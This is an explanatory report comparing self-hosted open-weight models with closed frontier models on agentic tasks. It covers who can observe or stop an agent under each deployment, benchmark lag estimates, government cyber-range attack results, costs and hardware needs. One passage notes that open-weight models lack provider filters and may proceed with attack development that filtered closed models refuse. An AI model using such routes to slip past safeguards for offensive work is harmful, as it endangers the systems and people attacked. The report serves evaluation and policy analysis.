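# Self-hosted open-weight models and frontier models on agentic tasks: the capability gap and its consequences for oversight

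## What is a self-hosted open-weight model, and what is an agentic task?

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece. Since about 2025, people have increasingly run them as agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web. The developers of the strongest models keep them on their own machines and sell access. Other developers publish their models, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. A self-hosted model runs on machines its user controls, whether owned or rented. The choice between self-hosting a model and buying access to one affects how capable an agent is and determines who can watch it, restrict it or switch it off.

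### Weights, inference and degrees of openness

A model consists mostly of its weights, the billions or sometimes trillions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts its training data well. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), describes them as "the learned parameters determining how models process information".

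Inference means running a trained model. Software cuts the input into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and passes them through the weights in a long series of multiplications. This produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In any practical setup, whoever runs the inference therefore handles the user's input and the model's output in readable form, which affects both privacy and oversight.

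An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Once other people have copied the weights, no company or government can recall them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to a service, so access can end suddenly. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep non-Americans away from its two most powerful models. Faced with the complexity of screening its users, Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

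"Open-source" is a stronger claim than "open-weight", though journalists often treat the two as synonyms. A fully open-source release includes the training code and training data along with the weights, so that outsiders can inspect what went into the model and, with enough money, rebuild it. Hardly any well-known release includes all of these. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the account of its training data that the usual definition, from the Open Source Initiative, calls for. It also mentions a fuller release, from a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

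Weights alone are enough to run a model and to fine-tune it, which means training it further on one's own data. The fine-tuned model need not be open. Uren (2026) recounts in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built a proprietary coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

### Where the model runs, and who sees the traffic

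An open-weight model can run in any of the five arrangements below. A closed model normally runs only in the first.

| Arrangement | Who runs the inference | Who can read prompts and replies | What else outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer | Little, unless the request passes through an intermediary |
| A third-party host serving open weights | The hosting company | The host, and any intermediary on the way | The model's developer sees nothing |
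| Rented cloud servers | The user, on a cloud company's machines | The user; the cloud company controls the hardware but does not handle the requests | The cloud company sees the account, the type of machine, the hours and the volume of network traffic |
| An organisation's own servers | The organisation | The organisation's own staff | Only traffic that leaves the building |
| A workstation or laptop | One person | That person | Only traffic that leaves the machine |

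Open weights alone do not provide privacy. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its weights but also sells access to its models, and customers of that service send DeepSeek their text just as ChatGPT customers send theirs to OpenAI. When a third party hosts the model, the host can read the text instead of the developer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the volume of one such host, Fireworks, at more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. Many customers reach hosts through a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards each request to the model the customer chooses and keeps the billing records.

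The first two arrangements have a provider, a company that runs the model as a service and handles every request to it. The other three do not, and all three count as self-hosting. Rented servers are the least clear-cut of these, because the cloud company could in principle read the memory or disks of its own machines. A contract, sometimes backed by hardware encryption, keeps it from doing so. Normally the company knows how many processors a customer has rented and for how long, but not what the customer asked the model to do.

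Local deployment is self-hosting on hardware the user owns, and data protection is a common reason for it. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data* describes a week in which three companies each released a model small enough to run on a laptop or a single chip, which would let a bank keep customer data on its own premises. Many firms combine local deployment with other arrangements. Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Financial Times reporting, says that the data centre operator Digital Realty built an internal chat tool on open-weight models and never puts customer data into closed external models. The firm chooses a model for each task based on the task's sensitivity and complexity.

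Dawn's reporter wrote that the maker of a downloaded model has no access to the user's data. This is true of the weights, which are an inert file, but the software around them may report usage to its maker or send search queries to a website.

### One pass of an agent's loop

Suppose that a small company's billing program crashes on invoices dated 29 February, and that one of the program's automatic tests fails as a result. A programmer wants an agent to find the bug in the code repository, the folder that holds the program and its history, and to fix it. In this case the programmer is the operator, the person who sets the agent to work and gives it tools and permissions. One pass of the loop goes like this:

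1. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a block of text. It contains standing instructions, the programmer's request and a description of each available tool: one that reads a file, one that edits a file, one that runs a command.
2. The harness sends this text to the model, wherever the model runs. Inference produces a reply, and the reply contains a request in a fixed format to run the test suite.
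3. The harness checks the request against its permissions. The programmer has allowed test runs inside the project folder without confirmation, and has required confirmation for deleting files or reaching the internet.
4. The harness runs the tests and captures the output, which includes an error message pointing to a line in the file that handles dates.
5. The harness adds that output to the text so far, and the next pass begins with the longer text.

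On the second pass, the model's reply is a request to read the file with the faulty line. The third reply is a request to change that line, and the fourth is a request to run the tests again. When the tests pass, the next reply is a short summary with no tool request, and the harness stops.

The model produces only text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, such as reading or editing a file. Weights that are harmless in a chat window are therefore consequential in a harness with broad permissions. Step 5 matters because the model keeps no memory between passes. It has to receive the record of the work again each time, whether the harness resends it or the service stores a copy.

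An agentic task is one that takes many such passes because no single reply can complete it. Tests of language models have moved toward such tasks. Cloutier and colleagues recall that the standard benchmarks in 2023 consisted of multiple-choice questions, word problems and programming exercises confined to single functions. For the agents of 2026, they chose Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking and DeepSWE, which together cover software engineering, deep research and knowledge work.

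Results on agentic tasks depend on both the model and its harness. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, scored higher on their benchmarks than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but they judged Opus 4.5 the better product to use. They credit Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and say OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, was comparatively crude at the time. This is an opinion about user experience, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to check which harness was used for any score.

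### A local agent need not be a local model

Claude Code and Codex can run in a terminal on the programmer's own computer. They can be called local agents because they change files and run commands there, but their models run in a data centre. In the billing example, the harness sends the provider the test output, the contents of the date file and every later file the agent opens, for the next round of inference. The provider can also refuse a request or close the account, which would stop the agent mid-task.

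Many harnesses accept any model that responds in a common format, so the programmer could keep the same harness and switch to an open-weight model, running either on a third-party host or on their own machine. Some companies run both the harness and the model on their own servers and show the customer only the finished change. Oversight therefore requires knowing both where the model runs and where the harness runs, and the phrase "local agent" usually describes only where the harness runs.

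### The leading models at the end of 2026, and two ways to compare them

Frontier models are the most capable models, open or closed, at a given date. Since 2023, almost all of them have been closed. The two leading models at the end of 2026, both closed, are Claude Fable 5.2, announced on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, for organisations that Anthropic has approved. Fable 5.2 and Astra top the general capabilities index of the research organisation Epoch AI. The leading open-weight model is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, and the strongest from a US developer is Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December. On 3 December, Raschka (*How Far Behind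 Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, where Fable 5.2 scored 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and Ergo 323. His comparison covers only publicly available models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

Raschka's figures compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one. That comparison suits somebody who buys from a host or can afford a rack of data-centre processors. Somebody with a workstation needs to compare the best closed model with whatever open-weight model fits on the machine. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because "open-weight" sounds like "runs on my computer", but their results are far apart. Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* includes separate studies of the lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. A May 2026 study found a lag of about four months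 for the best open-weight models, while an older study, from August 2025, found a lag of up to a year for models that fit on consumer graphics processors. An organisation with one good server falls somewhere between the two.

Open-weight models vary greatly in size. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest one from a Chinese laboratory had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of a report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion, about a hundredth as many as the largest of those models. This smaller model set the site's record for the fastest rise in likes after release, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), which relays the count from Hugging Face's autumn report.

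Small models also dominate downloads. 腾讯科技 reports that, among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time Hugging Face downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. An all-time count favours small models because they have been around for longer, and automated systems download the same file repeatedly. Even so, the models at the top of the rankings clearly make up a small share of downloads.

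### How much open-weight use is self-hosted?

Nobody appears to have published a direct figure, but companies that carry or serve traffic for others have published counts, which have risen steeply. On Vercel's gateway, which forwards developers' requests to various models, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to figures relayed by Infostart. *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* (Marchandon, for Reuters) summarises a study by the consultancy Capgemini, which found that open-weight models took 72% of OpenRouter traffic in September 2026. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports lower shares from the data company Databricks, at 7.3% of enterprise tokens in July and 30.9% in November.

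These shares differ because the customers differ, and they are much smaller when measured by spending. In the month when open-weight models had 72% of OpenRouter's traffic, they had only 27% of its spending. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that they had 29% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in June but less than 4% of spending, though it notes that one gateway is not the whole market.

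Someone who runs Kimi on their own servers sends nothing through OpenRouter, so its figures don't include them. OpenRouter's data showed 60% of American token requests going to open-weight models in August. In a November 2026 report that Uren discusses, US House committee members warned that router data could "drastically understate" how widespread Chinese open-weight models are, because it misses self-hosted use. They are right that the data understates this, but that doesn't tell us by how much.

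The telecommunications company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models, with a target of 70% within a year, according to Infostart. Even if AT&T processed all of those tokens on its own machines, Fireworks alone would still process nearly 900 times as many each day. This suggests, but does not prove, that hosting companies process most open-weight tokens.

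Surveys have not yet filled this gap in the data. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 79% of the developers they asked use open models and 71% use closed ones, with half using both, but the figures do not show whether developers download the open models or buy access to them. Firms may not be able to say which they do. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) draws on a September survey of organisations with 100 or more employees, and 27% of those that answered could not say with confidence which of their models are open-weight.

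## How far behind are the best open-weight models on agentic work?

Most evaluations from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The larger estimates tend to come from long tasks and from tests that the evaluator keeps private. The estimates differ partly because the tests require different things of a model, and partly because evaluators convert scores into months in different ways.

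### From a score to a number of months

An evaluator computes a lag by running an open-weight model through a set of tests, finding the closed model whose results it matches, and counting the time between the two release dates. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Its lag is 4.3 months if it matches Claude Opus 4.6 (released 5 February 2026), 6.1 months if it only matches GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025), and 6.7 months if it only matches Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025).

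The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but on long simulated attacks it got only as far as Opus 4.5 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) estimates a gap of 3.4 months using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks. GLM-5.2 drew level with GPT-5.4 on that index.

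The matching rules also differ. The two institutes name the closed model whose results look most similar. yaroslavvb uses a mechanical rule. If an open-weight model released on date D scores S, the lag is D − T, where T is the first date on which any closed model scored at least S. This rule requires no judgement, but it doesn't account for measurement error, and a one-point difference in score can move T by weeks.

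A lag in months also doesn't measure the current gap in scores. In yaroslavvb's data, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is the time since closed models passed 51. It doesn't predict when an open-weight model will reach 60, which depends on whether open-weight developers can repeat the latest closed advances at the same speed.

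Users can self-host a model only once its weights are released, which can be later than its launch. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the weights for 27 July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected partners. In such cases, using the launch date to calculate the lag behind frontier models understates it by about two weeks.

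### Why Epoch's eight points come out as four months

In Epoch AI's May 2026 study, the best open-weight model scored on average 8 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best closed one, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. This seems inconsistent with the study's four-month lag, because the best score on the index has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes 6.4 to 6.9 months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

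The explanation is that Epoch defines catching up generously. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. To judge significance, it randomly resampled its benchmark scores many times and refitted the index to each sample. An open-weight model counted as level with an older leader even if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of these samples.

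Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and has an index score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, has 153.5. On a strict reading, K2.6 has not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag on release day is measured from November and comes to five months. But the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap, at 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. Under the 5% rule, Gemini 3 Pro probably counts as matched, and the lag is measured from the release of a later, clearly better model.

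When Epoch required the open-weight model's own estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. Six months is close to the lag that 8 points would suggest. Four months is the shortest lag consistent with the data, and six is nearer to a best guess.

Epoch averages the lag over days, so its figures are longer than a lag measured on the day an open-weight model is released. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model arrives. K2.6's five-month lag in April would have grown to more than six months by the end of May.

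Epoch gives two reasons why even its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. The index also covers only models with enough public results, and the leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their best models. An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, so open-weight models seem to have fallen slightly further behind, if anything has changed.

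The index mixes agentic tests with ordinary questions. Epoch has also built a version restricted to cybersecurity, where more of the work is agentic. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on that version. In September, Epoch AI found a seven-month lag on a visual reasoning test that uses 60 photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Scores published later may not be comparable with these, because Epoch changed the statistical model behind its main index on 4 November (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

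### CAISI's results on public and private tests

The longest estimated lag comes from CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which put the model about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In DeepSeek's own report, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The six-month difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

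CAISI combines the results using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of results, which lets it compare models that did not all take the same tests. It reports abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

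The formula has one ability number per model, and this hides a lot. A model that is excellent at mathematics and weak at long programming jobs gets a middling score, and CAISI gave the five fields equal weight. For somebody who wants to run an agent, the separate results are more informative. These are CAISI's July figures for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model that was then publicly available:

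| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Are the tasks public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real code repositories | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | Yes | 39.3 | 48.4 |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 |
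| PortBench | Rewrite a command-line program in another programming language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 |

GLM-5.2 ties with Opus 4.8 on the science questions but trails it by 12 points on repairing code and by 19 points on PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench and scores it by the share of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes. Each model's margin of error on PortBench is 4 to 5 points, too small to explain the 19-point gap. GLM-5.2 also scored well below the older Opus 4.6, which had 60% in CAISI's spring evaluation, and about the same as GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap closed model with 41%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

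Open-weight developers may well train for the public tests, but these numbers don't prove it. PortBench's tasks are private, unlike GPQA Diamond's, but they are also much longer. ExploitBench is public, yet GLM-5.2 earned only 56% of Opus 4.8's score there, compared with 69% on PortBench. Long tasks are therefore enough to produce a large gap, even on a public test.

A gap can also appear on private tests with short tasks. CAISI tested the models on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of short abstract puzzles, using a set that few outsiders have seen. V4 Pro solved 46% of the puzzles and Opus 4.6 solved 63%, although the two were within a point of each other on GPQA Diamond. But abstract puzzles also test a different skill from science questions. Isolating the effect of training on public tests would require comparing scores on a public benchmark with scores on a private one of the same kind and difficulty.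 CAISI has not reported such an experiment.

The tie on GPQA Diamond is weaker evidence of equal capability than it seems, because all five models in CAISI's July results, from DeepSeek V4 Pro to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview, scored between 90 and 96 on it. Scores vary more on PortBench, where Mythos Preview scored 80.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0, so comparing GLM-5.2 only with Opus 4.8 understates how far GLM-5.2 was behind the best models.

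### Long attacks on a simulated network

The best evidence on long tasks comes from cybersecurity, because governments test models on it. AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a badly built cipher, at four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels, which puts it four months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

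The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated network that an agent has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attack takes 32 steps in sequence, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier, and V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best closed model of its time.

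Here the same evaluator tested the same models in the same field, and both lags were longer on the long task. AISI treats the range results as the weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many narrow tasks. It also notes that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for one particular step or because it loses track of a long plan.

With the other results added, the lags for the two open-weight models look like this:

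| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months (Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) |
| AISI's 70 narrow cyber tasks | 5 months (Opus 4.5) | 4.3 months (Opus 4.6) |
| CAISI's overall estimate | about 8 months (GPT-5) | 6.1 months (GPT-5.2) |
| The 32-step network attack | over 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) | 6.7 months (Opus 4.5) |

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap on the range a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had done so before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten. With only ten runs, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below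 1% to above 40%, but a difference as large as one success against seven would rarely occur by chance if the two models were equally good.

Results were similar for exploit development. Kimi K3 captured 32% of the available points on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 captured 24%. (CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, which gives a rough idea of how much these scores vary between runs and set-ups.) The benchmark awards points for progress through a series of stages, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target. Kimi K3 reached the last stage in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models reached it in an average of 20. Partial credit therefore understates the gap for an attacker who needs to reach that stage.

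Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports results from a copy of Kimi K3 that Irregular hosted itself, so they apply directly to self-hosting. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, a suite of multi-stage attacks. No publicly evaluated model had solved one at the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. By that measure, Kimi K3 was perhaps half a year behind. On FrontierCyber, where the model looks for unknown flaws in real software, it made progress but produced no verified result. Irregular concludes that the remaining gap comes more from difficulty staying coherent over a long operation and recovering from setbacks than from a lack of security knowledge. This is an interpretation of run records, but it fits AISI's observation that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for eleven steps and then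 stopped.

GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is stronger again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it to Mythos Preview, which their employer Anthropic had announced five months earlier as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. They judge that GLM-5.3 also has strong capabilities of this kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in how the public sees open-weight releases, but CAISI, which doesn't sell models, rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. The comparison doesn't show that the two models would score the same, so the five months is not a measured lag.

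### Coding, office work and computer use

Outside cybersecurity, there is little independent evidence on long tasks. The most helpful measure would be the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. The research organisation METR popularised this measure by applying it to closed models, but it does not seem to have published a time horizon for any of the leading open-weight models from the summer of 2026. The nearest substitute again concerns hacking. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* describes a study that used 291 tasks and time estimates from ten security professionals. The best models had a time horizon of 3.2 hours, and GLM-5, an open-weight model from February 2026, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. That gap is consistent with the other cyber results, but applying it to bookkeeping or web research would require further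 evidence.

Programming has somewhat better coverage. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes a ranking on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software projects. GLM-5.3 came second, behind Claude Fable 5 and ahead of every other closed model listed. Its average rank was 4.50, against 2.88 for Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 came fifth. GLM-5.3 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The result is hard to reconcile with a uniform lag of half a year. It may reflect real progress since GLM-5.2, or a good fit between the model, the harness and these projects. PortBench figures from CAISI for GLM-5.3 would help distinguish between these explanations, but its September assessment covered cyber capabilities.

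Cloutier and colleagues also think that the summer's releases marked a change. They judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue, and say that DeepSeek's acclaimed R1 of January 2025 never did economically valuable work. They object to measuring all models with a single fixed set of benchmarks, because old tests are too easy to separate new models and new tests are so hard that old models all score near zero. yaroslavvb's index has the second problem, since it uses hard tests from 2026, including Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works through a command line. He warns that the order of the 2023 models is mostly noise. His widest gap, 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, is also less reliable than his recent figures.

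None of the benchmarks in CAISI's July results covers office work or computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary software through the screen. Closed developers publish such results, but they tend to compare their models with one another's. The lack of comparisons with open-weight models matters most for the models released between September and November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. On the second version of FrontierSWE, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work.

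GLM-5.3 therefore placed second before two further Claude releases, and on an earlier version of the test. Raschka's December comparison is one of the few that puts the newest open-weight and frontier models on a single scale. It places Kimi K3.1 Pro 31 points below Fable 5.2, but it is a composite index and gives the gap in points, not months. How far K3.1 Pro trails on long tasks will remain unknown until an independent evaluator runs it through a test like PortBench or The Last Ones.

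Frontier models can also fall short of what a job requires. In November, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. For such work, a buyer may care less about how far open-weight models trail than about whether any model can do the job.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Part of the measured gap may arise because evaluators know how to get the best out of Claude and GPT and put less effort into open-weight models. AISI did no special tuning and expects that it slightly underestimated the open-weight models. To guard against this, CAISI used the settings that developers recommend, reproduced some of their published scores to rule out a faulty installation, and adopted a prompt from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. It stored the model's weights at 8 bits each, half the original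 precision, because Z.ai appears to serve its own customers that way. For most agentic tests it also ran every model in the same simple harness, so closed models went without the harnesses their developers built for them. The net effect could favor either group, and a better harness might help a weaker model more.

Token limits may also affect the measured gap, since a model that needs more tokens to reach an answer runs out sooner. AISI repeated the narrow tasks with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, using its full set of 96, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. On the long attack, GLM-5.2 stalled at a particular stage, which suggests that more tokens alone would not have helped it get much further. CAISI reports no such check for PortBench, where each model had the equivalent of 1 million tokens under a formula that counts output in full and repeated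 input at a small fraction. A larger budget might shrink the 19-point gap, or it might help Opus 4.8 just as much.

The objection about private tests is harder to answer, because nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench or check whether its programs or languages happen to favor American models. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish an in-depth description, but its July report describes the test in two sentences. CAISI is also part of the US government, which regards China as a competitor in AI. Its private results are credible mainly because public tests also show a gap. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it on ExploitBench, where CAISI found a gap of 17 points, and British evaluators reached similar conclusions with their own material. Exact figures based on PortBench alone deserve more caution than the direction of the gap.

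CAISI tested the closed models without their system-level safeguards, which are the classifiers and other filters that a provider places around a model. The public versions have these safeguards on, so Opus 4.8 may refuse an ordinary customer's request to develop an attack where GLM-5.2 would continue. In practice, the open-weight model can therefore be more useful for that purpose. CAISI's results suit defenders who want to know how long they have until a given ability is freely available, because that estimate depends on the full strength of the closed models. They are less suited to a security firm choosing a product, which needs to know how the versions it can buy perform. The filters probably make little difference for tasks such as porting a program.

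### What a run costs

Open-weight models are usually cheaper for the same amount of text, but the saving varies widely. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on its cyber ranges at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere and may have paid a different amount.

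V4 Pro's tiny figure relates to repeated input. Most of what an agent's model reads is the record of its earlier passes, and providers charge much less for this input because they store the results of processing it the first time. In CAISI's price list from May, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $0.0145 for repeated input, less than a hundredth as much.

The saving depends heavily on which closed model is used for comparison. AISI used former flagships. CAISI looked for a closed model of similar ability and price and chose GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. A user who needs only V4 Pro's level of ability could therefore get it from OpenAI for roughly the same price.

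Prices per token can also mislead when two models use very different numbers of tokens for the same task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but OpenAI says Astra completed Agents' Last Exam for 5% of what Fable 5.2 cost.

AISI's comparison of cost per task leaves out the cost of failed runs, because it covers only tasks that both models always solve. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs and the best closed model in seven of ten. If those rates held, one complete attack would take an average of ten runs with Kimi K3 and about 1.4 with the closed model. Kimi K3 would then be cheaper only if each run cost less than a seventh as much as a run of the closed model.

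## How much more is lost when the model runs on hardware one owns?

The best open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months, but they need servers that few people own. Someone with a gaming PC or a laptop has to run a smaller model or a compressed copy of a large one, and often has to limit how much text the model can process at once. In the tests published so far, using a much smaller model reduces capability more than compression does, provided the compression leaves about 4 bits per weight. Faulty serving software can reduce capability more than either.

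### How much memory a model needs

The weights of a model take up

bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Inference needs working memory on top of that, and this grows with the context, which is all the text the model is processing. Developers commonly train and release weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits, and 4 is a common choice on home machines. At 4 bits the rule gives these sizes:

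| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that holds them | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | One gaming card with 24 or 32 GB | Under $2,500 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | Two workstation cards with 96 GB each | Well over $10,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | A server with eight data-centre accelerators | Several hundred thousand dollars |

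The first price is Epoch AI's August 2025 figure for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory. The other two are only order-of-magnitude estimates, since buyers usually negotiate server prices.

Real files are somewhat larger than the rule suggests. Kimi K3 is 1.56 TB because Moonshot AI stores most of its weights at 4 bits and the rest at 16, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models. AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its MI355X accelerators, each with 288 GB, which left about 740 GB for working memory. Moonshot trained the model for 4-bit weights, so a "4-bit version" saves no memory, as a commenter on Hugging Face explained to someone who expected to run it in 640 GB.

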